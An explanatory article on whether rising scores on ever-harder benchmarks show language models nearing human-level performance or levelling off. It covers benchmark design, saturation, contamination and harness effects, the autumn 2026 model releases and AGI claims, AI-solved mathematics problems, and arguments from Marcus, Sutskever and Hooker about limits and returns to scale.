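# Do harder benchmark passes show language models nearing human-level performance, or levelling off?

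## What benchmark scores are, and what "plateau" can mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs further to answer questions, write software and carry out jobs on a computer. Researchers track the models' progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores let researchers compare models with each other and sometimes with people. Since 2018, models have passed one well-known benchmark after another, in some cases within about a year, but there is no agreement on what this shows.

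Four releases in the autumn of 2026 sharpened the disagreement. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* takes AGI to mean AI that can learn and reason like humans. However, it reports that Astra scored no higher than the model before it on the Intelligence Index, a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and, as PYMNTS reported, passed Carbon to top the same index with a score of 65. OpenAI released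 GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

### How a test produces a number

MMLU, an older benchmark, shows the procedure at its simplest. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them practice questions for real exams. The researchers gave the model a line naming the subject, up to five sample questions with their answers, and then the new question with the answer left blank. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of right answers. Random guessing scores 25%, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%.

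Without the sample questions in the prompt, the same GPT-3 scored about 37.7%, six points lower. A score therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model.

Test conditions matter more now because many current tests involve tasks with many steps. The model works through these inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use. In the most extreme case, Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in one harness and 62.7% in another.

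Smaller differences in test conditions are easier to miss. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the models ran at different effort settings, Fable on its maximum and Astra on one that OpenAI calls "xhigh". Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. Fable is designed to pass a request to an earlier Anthropic model when its safeguards block it, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). On a 122-task test, passing all nine of those tasks instead of failing them all would raise a score by about seven points. OpenAI's lead may well be real, but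 its size is less certain than the 5.5-point figure suggests.

Companies train models on text gathered in bulk, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions, its answers or close copies of them, the model may simply remember them. Researchers call this contamination. The usual defence is a hidden test set, which is not published. For some of the tasks in GLUE, an early benchmark, the organisers kept the correct answers private. Developers ran their system on the questions, uploaded its output to a website and got a score back. Other organisers publish one set of questions and hold back a second. A model that does much better on the public set than on the private one has probably learned to answer those particular questions without learning the subject.

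People most want to compare a model's score with the human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on the benchmark under stated conditions. MMLU was published with two human baselines. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the marks of top exam candidates where they had them and an educated guess where they did not. When MMLU came out, GPT-3's score was already above the first baseline but less than half of the second. "Human-level performance" is therefore meaningful only when it specifies which people, on which tasks and under what conditions.

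### Build, pass, replace

Benchmarks have a life cycle. Researchers build a test that current models fail, later models pass it, and researchers build a harder one. Five tests make up the best-known line of descent:

- GLUE, April 2018: Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, averaged scores on nine tasks in understanding English sentences, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.
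- SuperGLUE, May 2019: Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, assembled eight harder tasks because the best system had reached 88.4 on GLUE, against 87.1 for people without special training.
- MMLU, September 2020: Hendrycks and colleagues turned from language skills to school and professional knowledge, since models had drawn roughly level with people on SuperGLUE in about a year.
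- GPQA, 2024: domain experts wrote 448 science questions on which, by the account in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts in the field scored 65%, skilled outsiders with web access 34%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 39%.
- Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025: Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, published 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects because leading models now scored above 90% on MMLU, and the best model they tested got 13.4%.

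Scores on the last two benchmarks also rose quickly. In December 2025, Buntz (2025) compiled the companies' own figures in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*. They ranged from 87% to 94% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of GPQA's 198 hardest questions, and from 25% to 41% on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam had tripled in eleven months but were still short of the 50% that Phan and colleagues had thought plausible by the end of the year.

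How a benchmark's builders choose their questions affects the shape of such a curve. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues took about 30 proposals from other researchers, tested the workable ones on a model and a group of people, and dropped any that were too easy for the model or too hard for untrained people. Humanity's Last Exam went further by having contributors test every question on several leading models first and rejecting those the models could answer. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, and expert reviewers picked the final set from those.

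The low opening scores were therefore partly a result of the filter, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that models answer inconsistently from one run to the next, and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A question may have survived the filter because it is hard or because a few models happened to miss it, and a later model will answer some of the second kind correctly without being much better. The scale is also arbitrary, because its zero point was set by what the models of late 2024 failed to answer, and a score of 50% does not mean half of what an expert can do.

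A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that their results no longer tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition and found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined. It distinguishes saturation from human-level performance. Models can all score above the human baseline and still differ measurably from each other, so the benchmark can still be used to compare them.

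To "tell apart" two models here means to show that the gap between their scores is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The usual standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is about 1.8 percentage points for a score of 93% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Two models scoring near that level therefore have to differ by roughly five points, if their results are treated as independent. Four of the five scores in Buntz's comparison lay between 91.9% and 93.8%, so the order of those four means very little.

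People have read the same cycle in opposite ways from the start. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of the practice, describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE became a general marker of progress for the whole field of language processing. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that models with near-human scores on those two tests were still clearly well below people at understanding language as a whole, so the tests must be missing something important. They were questioning the tests' construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The doubt is fair, but if someone raises it after every pass and never before one, no score a model gets can count as success.

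### Three things people call a plateau

When people say that AI has hit a plateau, they may mean that scores on some benchmark have stopped rising (a score plateau). They may instead mean that models have stopped getting more capable, or are improving much more slowly (an ability plateau). Or they may mean that they can't see what is better about a new model when they use it.

Any one of these can happen without the other two. Suppose a girl's teacher sets ten times-table questions every Friday. Once she gets all ten right each week, her mark cannot rise, even though she has moved on to fractions and her younger brother notices the improvement when she helps him with his homework. Now suppose she stops learning, but the teacher keeps reusing the same few papers. Her marks rise because she remembers the answers, and her parents, who see the marks and hear quicker replies, think she is improving.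 Finally, suppose she does improve, and her marks on harder papers rise too. Her grandfather notices no change, because he only ever asks her to add up the shopping bill, which she could already do two years ago.

Language models offer cases of each, some clearer than others. In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (Stanford HAI, April 2023), Vanessa Parli summed up a review of more than 50 vision, language and speech benchmarks, most of which had shown minimal progress over the past year. The best accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, had risen by a tenth of a percentage point from 91%. The flat scores of 2022 did not establish that ability had levelled off. Over the next two and a half years, models went from 39% on GPQA at its release to about 90% on its hardest questions, although whether those gains reflect ability is disputed.

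Scores can also stall well below 100%, which may be due to limits in the models or flaws in the test. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models score close together but well below the maximum. They cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had faulty checks that rejected working solutions, so better models would not have scored much higher on those tasks.

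An ability plateau behind rising scores is harder to document, because nobody observes ability directly. People infer it from scores and from experience with the models, and both are in question here. Scores can rise while ability stays the same. GPT-3 gained six points on MMLU when it was given a handful of sample questions, and Astra gained 37 on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness. A company that tests each new model under slightly more favourable conditions than the last could therefore report rising scores for models of equal ability. To show that this has happened, a critic would need results for old and new models under the same conditions.

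Anthropic's advice to customers gives an example of the third kind. Mediasat points out that the company still recommends an earlier model, Opus 5.5, for everyday tasks, although Fable 5.2 beats it on nearly every test the company ran. Customers who follow that advice will see almost none of the improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a less clear example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts it 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz, who gathers users' reactions to new models in his newsletter thezvi, found the reactions to this one mostly negative. Every, a company whose team of 30 tries new models on its own work, reported that nobody who tested it went back to it. Some people with hard mathematical problems were delighted, including one who finished a project after two months of work with Opus 5.5. These comments are not a representative sample, and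 the complaints were often about something other than a lack of progress. Every thought the model had become worse at writing, and Mowshowitz found it poor at working out what the user wanted. Some users had therefore noticed a loss in skills that the headline benchmarks hardly measure, rather than failing to notice a gain.

Much of the argument over the autumn releases mixes these meanings, with one side citing scores and the other citing experience. Three views underlie it. The first is that each harder test the models pass is real progress toward human-level performance. The second is that developers are fitting their models to the tests while the models' real ability levels off. The third is that "human level" has no single threshold, because models are far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, and the answer depends on which people they are compared with.

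## The case that passing harder tests is progress toward human level

The people who see the passes as real progress disagree about how far the models have come. In a comment on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that they had had it for more than two years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI is already starting to move past human-level AGI toward systems smarter than all humans combined, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told an audience at Davos that models would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, then partly backed away from the claim, according to Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. Altman, Amodei and Huang all sell AI or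 the chips it runs on.

Greg Brockman hedged his remarks of 3 September more than the headlines suggest. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes an account in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. When reporters pressed him, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI much more specifically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's launch page for Astra does not say that the model is AGI. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert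 panel would have to verify a formal declaration of AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

Brockman was therefore stating a personal belief about a term he did not define precisely. The case for the view rests on four arguments, which others have made more carefully.

### Many tests at once

Earlier landmark AI systems were each trained for one purpose, such as playing Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold). Language models were also trained for a single purpose, but the writer Robin Sloan thinks the scale of their training produced something new and that "generality has been achieved" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026).

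The argument from breadth is that a program fitted to a single test gets better at that test and at little else, while each new language model gets better at many unrelated tests at once, so something general must have improved.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. Scores rose from 18% with Sol to 41% with Astra on multistep business workflows, from 56% to 88% on working out the logic of software without its source code, and from 22% to 65% on a set of scientific computing tasks. On transcribing the sheet music of string quartets, Sol scored 0.19 and Astra 0.84 out of 1. Astra beat Sol on every capability test for which OpenAI published both scores.

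But OpenAI chose those tests, and some of the gains were tiny. On LifeSciBench, a biology test where models still have plenty of room to improve, Astra went from 59.9% to 60.3%. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents.

A bigger problem for the inference is how companies now train their models. OpenAI says that it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments. If a developer trains a model separately for coding, spreadsheets and chemistry, its scores can rise in all three without any general ability behind them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can raise with enough training data. A model that improves on forty tests can't have been fitted to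 only one of them, but it may have been fitted to all forty.

### Limits that did not hold

Critics have often named something that models could not do, and models have often done it soon afterwards. The second argument is that models will probably overcome today's supposed limits too, because the case for these limits rests on the same kind of reasoning as the case for the earlier ones.

Mathematics has the clearest record. High school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024, according to *FrontierMath* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. By the end of 2025, systems were solving problems designed to be solvable only by top human experts. OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark.

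In a February 2026 discussion on Leiter Reports, commenters disagreed about what to conclude from a test that models still failed. One cited the statistician Gary Smith, who asks models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. The models draw a decent possum but place the labels almost at random, so "ear" may point to a foot. The commenter took this as a sign that text cannot replace experience of the world. Another, who said he was usually sceptical, blamed the way developers had added vision to language models and expected the models to pass the test within one to three years. But he also thought that models of the current design might be unable to go beyond the patterns in their training data.

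The record of models overcoming predicted limits is less impressive than it looks, because only the limits they overcome make news. When a model passes a test that a critic expected it to fail, the critic may have underestimated the model or overestimated the ability the test requires. The pass is evidence of progress toward human level only in the first case.

### Problems without an answer key

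A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. If it solves such a problem, and the solution passes a check that doesn't depend on the model, it must have some real ability in the subject. This argument became much stronger during 2026.

The best documented case is the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that a simple grid was close to the best arrangement, with the number of pairs growing barely faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model found a better arrangement, and nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Will Sawin of Princeton put the gain at roughly one per cent more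 pairs per doubling of the points. That corresponds to growth of about *n*^1.014, whereas Erdős expected the exponent to approach 1 as *n* grows.

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, explained why people had missed it. The finder had to spend a long time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, restate the grid in terms of number fields and know a specialised theory about those fields. He wrote that the AI did all of this with "superhuman levels of patience".

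Persistence also mattered for the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for about 50 years. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it in just under an hour, with 64 subagents working in parallel. Bloom called the proof very nice but said it was "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*). He expects AI to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory and persistence, but thinks these are probably a small share of all open problems.

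In August OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems, and it supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Sol and Anthropic's Fable later proved at least one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to a reaction collected in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Astra may therefore have succeeded partly because someone gave it these problems to try. OpenAI has acknowledged that it tried other major problems and failed, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that it hasn't disclosed how many, so nobody else can calculate a success rate.

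Epoch AI's benchmark of open Erdős problems contains 68 problems, which Bloom picked from the 652 open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 between them (Epoch AI, 2026). No model that Epoch had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, before any of those solutions existed.

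OpenAI followed on 6 October with 722 papers from an internal model, a count given in The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reports that the company had claimed in September to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward.

Even without these latest claims, the unit distance proof shows that fitting models to answer keys cannot fully explain their rising mathematics scores. It is weaker evidence about other fields. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can try thousands of variations and keep the one that works, but few other kinds of work can be checked this way.

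### One standard for people and machines

None of this says what would count as human level. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego tried to settle that in a comment that *Nature* published in February 2026. They define general intelligence as breadth, meaning abilities in many domains, together with depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. Their conclusion, in Chen's words to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". The argument behind it is a demand for consistency:

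1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do. Nobody looks inside their heads first.
2. Language models now provide the same kind of evidence, and more of it than we ask of any one person.
3. Nothing else we know about the models justifies a stricter standard for them.
4. We should therefore credit the models with general intelligence too.

To support the second premise, the four sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The next is gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They say current models have reached the first two. They also reject several extra requirements, such as freedom from error, mastery of every subject and a body. On the last point, they point out that Stephen Hawking dealt with the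 world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Most of the published replies attack the third premise. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, asks readers to imagine a huge look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that when we judge a person by their answers, our evidence includes knowing that a human brain produced them. Similarly, a glance is enough to recognise fruit in an ordinary shop, but not if you know that people have been making convincing fakes.

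In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says that we have a rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in language models, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, but not in people. He would accept a claim of AGI only with evidence that this known mechanism cannot fully account for the system's behaviour. No program could pass that test, because its mechanism produces everything it does. Naming the mechanism also doesn't explain the behaviour in any detail. Bergen himself says that researchers do not understand why these systems work as well as they do.

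The most damaging reply uses evidence rather than thought experiments. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in *Nature*, describes a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. That difference is visible in behaviour, so it counts against the second premise as well as the third. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount the solved Erdős problems as rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes applied to questions that had stayed open because few people knew of them. Bloom's account of the two proofs gives some support to the claim about recombination. The claim about obscurity does not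 fit the unit distance problem, which a standard reference work calls possibly the best known in its field.

Other critics questioned the definition. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, pointed out that the comment starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later calls it a bias toward humans to require tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the four switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks the procedure is circular because engineers build the models to produce the signs of intelligence that the tests are meant to detect.

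The demand for consistency is a valid objection to anyone who accepts an exam result as proof that a person can reason but rejects the same result from a machine without giving a reason. Maudlin and Quattrociocchi's group do give reasons, and an appeal to fairness alone doesn't answer them.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of the view suspect that people invent such reasons after the fact. This is known as the AI effect: once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thinks people keep humanity special by dismissing those skills as merely mechanical. Scientific American reports his argument and gives the example of chess, which lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It also notes that when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, with judges taking it for the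 human 73% of the time, the result barely made the news.

Demanding a harder test is fair if the old one was a poor proxy for the ability people cared about, but not if the only reason is that a machine passed it. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the practice in general because researchers need more sensitive tests as they learn more about a phenomenon. One way to check whether a particular change is fair is to ask whether anyone called the old test a poor proxy before a machine passed it.

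People had good reason to want a better test than the Turing test long before GPT-4.5. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a system could produce human-like output without any real thought behind it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* traces the modern debate to his argument. Eugene Goostman, a much simpler program than GPT-4.5, later reportedly passed a version of the test by using conversational tricks and exploiting gullible judges.

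Some observers judged Erdős's problems less reasonably. They concluded that all of his questions were trivial after AI systems solved some of the simpler ones, but solving easy problems doesn't show that the hard ones are trivial. Bloom responded with a list of the ten he considered most important, to show how much deep work such problems had inspired. A month later, OpenAI's model disproved one of the ten, the unit distance conjecture.

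People can also lower the standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that AGI used to mean robust competence across many environments, and that people now announce it based on benchmarks. Brockman's "spiritual concept" is open to the same complaint, since no result could show that a model falls short of it.

### What this view predicts

If passing harder tests reflects a growing general ability, models should also keep improving on tests written after their training, including in fields no developer targeted. Those gains should be much smaller than the gains on headline benchmarks if developers are mostly fitting models to tests.

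FrontierMath Erdős is a sharper test because its problems and budget stay fixed. If passing harder tests is progress toward human level, scores should keep rising even after models have solved the problems that need only known theory and patience, whereas if ability is levelling off, scores should stall at about that point.

Odd failures such as the mislabelled possum should also become rarer as overall scores rise. People who think machine ability is inherently uneven would expect equally strange new failures to replace them. Amodei has gone further than most by giving dates. He said in January 2026 that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year, so his first deadline is January 2027.

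## The case that language models are levelling off

Most people who doubt that language models are approaching human level accept that the models have improved, but their reasons for doubt differ. Some think that a program built to predict text will never reason reliably, however large it gets. Some think the method still works but that each further gain requires more resources than the last. Others say that benchmark scores are rising while users notice little difference.

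Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. A cheaper way of training could restart gains if they have become too expensive, but not if the method has a hard limit.

### A limit in the method

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on others. In August 2025 he wrote that a team at Arizona State University had found the same weakness in the latest models, and concluded, "That failing is principled" (reposted by Floor Sweepings, 2025).

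Marcus's argument would explain how scores can rise while the weakness stays. A model can do well on a test because it has seen enough similar questions, without having learned the rule behind them. More training data covers more cases and raises the score, but the model still fails on cases the data doesn't cover. Marcus thinks language models lack a world model, a description of the things in a situation and how they behave, which a system can update and reason from. He wants developers to build neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises patterns and conventional software plans and reasons with explicit rules. He still thinks AGI is possible, and in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he describes language models as useful groundwork for it.

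One of Marcus's main examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of discs. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that language models solved the puzzle for small stacks but failed on larger ones, as Marcus recounts in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He took this as a sign that the models had not learned a general solution.

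The breakdown could also come from occasional mistakes adding up. A stack of *n* discs needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 15 for four discs and 1,023 for ten. A system that knew the procedure but got one move in a thousand wrong would almost always finish the four-disc puzzle, but would finish the ten-disc one only about 36% of the time. Either way, the model is unreliable on long problems, which is part of Marcus's complaint.

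Researchers at Tufts University later compared a neurosymbolic system with two robot-control models that combine vision, language and action. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, Marcus reports, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the better of the two models succeeded 34% of the time. On a four-block version that was new to the systems, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 78% of the time and both models failed. But the puzzle suits a symbolic planner unusually well, so the study is weak evidence about work that can't be reduced to a few rules.

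Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks language models lack a world model, but he wants machines to learn one by observing the physical world. He has pointed out that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, that evolution might partly explain why people learn this quickly, because at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive.

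If Marcus is right, models should keep failing on unfamiliar problems even as their scores rise, and systems that use explicit symbolic models should do better. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games bear on both predictions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and that on 96% of the levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested.

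Marcus (2026) responded on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He thought the model looked "pretty impressive" and noted that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance", though he stressed that his view was very tentative. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and felt vindicated that an OpenAI product now built them. Nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, which he called "THE key question". He did not accept that Astra was AGI. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his complaint that people muddy the debate when they announce AGI without first defining it.

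Whether Astra vindicates Marcus depends on where its notes came from. He was right that an explicit model of a situation helps, but he has also urged developers to add classical AI techniques because he thinks language models plan and reason poorly without them. He was right about that too if OpenAI built symbolic software into Astra, but if Astra wrote its rules the way it writes any other text, a language model succeeded without those techniques. Marcus himself complained that outsiders knew too little about how the system works, so the question was still open when he claimed vindication. LeCun's argument is largely unaffected, because a game on a screen is a poor test of whether a machine understands the physical world.

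### Falling returns to scale

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power (compute). In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) says it is obviously true "at some level" that a bigger model with more compute gets better, and that this is the foundation of the whole industry, though he warns that the details are harder. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) give the usual form of the relationship, in which a model's error rate falls as a power law of compute: error = *aC*^(−*b*), where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

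That formula already implies diminishing returns. If *b* were 0.05, a hundred times more compute would cut the error by about a fifth, and cutting the remainder by another fifth would take another hundredfold increase. Sceptics therefore have to claim more than diminishing returns, either that results have fallen short of the curve or that moving along it no longer adds much useful ability. Marcus makes the first claim. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said in an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society that scaling laws are only "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and argued that the trend had already begun to fade.

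Sutskever's argument is closer to the view that language models are levelling off. He told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. The text available for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict what comes next, is finite. Companies have been putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a grade and adjusts. This takes a lot of compute for relatively little learning per attempt.

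He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that one out, it brings back the first. His main explanation was that developers use everything for pre-training but have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. They want the new model to look good at its launch, so they choose tasks inspired by the tests. A hidden test set would not catch the problem, because a model trained this way may never have seen a test question.

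Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and he thought current models were an extreme version of the first. He saw the underlying fault as models generalising "dramatically worse than people". Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them quickly. He concluded that people probably have a better general way of learning, and took their example as proof that a machine could have one too.

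That forecast covers only one way of building AI and leaves room for progress by another. Sutskever also has a stake in it, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and is trying a different approach. The mathematical results of 2026 only partly fit his analogy. The unit distance proof, which in Bloom's account took specialised theory and enormous patience, does sound like the work of the over-prepared student. But models have gone from solving problems with known answers to producing a new result in research mathematics, which is further than the analogy suggests they would get.

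Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab at the AI company Cohere, asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In her later *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) adds that Hooker finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, and that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's performance in pre-training, not its performance on tasks afterwards.

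In both pairs, the smaller model is also newer. Better data and methods can evidently make up for size, but researchers would have to compare large and small models built the same way at the same time to find out whether size still helps. Hooker's examples also fit badly with a plateau in ability. If developers can get better results from a model a twentieth as large, they are getting more ability out of each parameter than they used to. Her argument is a reason to doubt the next $500 billion of spending on chips, but it doesn't imply that AI as a whole is levelling off.

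Falling returns should have made progress in 2026 disappointing unless new ideas made up the difference. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had greatly underestimated progress. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which he had meant to continue the trend, were also too low.

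This is strong evidence against a general stall by 2026, but it doesn't settle whether returns to scale are falling. Companies spent far more than before and also changed their methods. In an interview quoted by R&D World, for example, Greg Brockman described a pre-training run that OpenAI had just finished as "maybe two years' worth of research". If the model was better, either scaling or the research of Sutskever's "age of research" could explain the improvement. Separating their effects would require knowing how much of each gain came from compute alone.

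### Higher scores, little gain for users

In August 2025, shortly after the cool reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, Cal Newport argued in *The New Yorker* that models were scoring higher on tests without becoming much more useful. Marcus made the same point in the magazine. He had told the news agency AFP in May that generative AI was too flawed to be transformative (The Star, *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, 2025). In an earlier interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said he thought it unlikely that language models would have created little economic value by 2030, but that if they had, he would attribute it to poor reliability.

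Programming is the clearest case against this view in 2026, and Marcus accepts it. In April he published a post about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, titled "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM" (listed in AI Fans' *Gary Marcus*). He has also written that generative AI has "clear value" in coding and is useful in a handful of other areas, but has otherwise been a net negative for society (quoted in Twyman's *Is AI Already Conscious?*). Harm to society is a separate complaint from levelling off, because a student who has a model write her essay, or a fraudster who has it write his emails, gains from it while other people lose.

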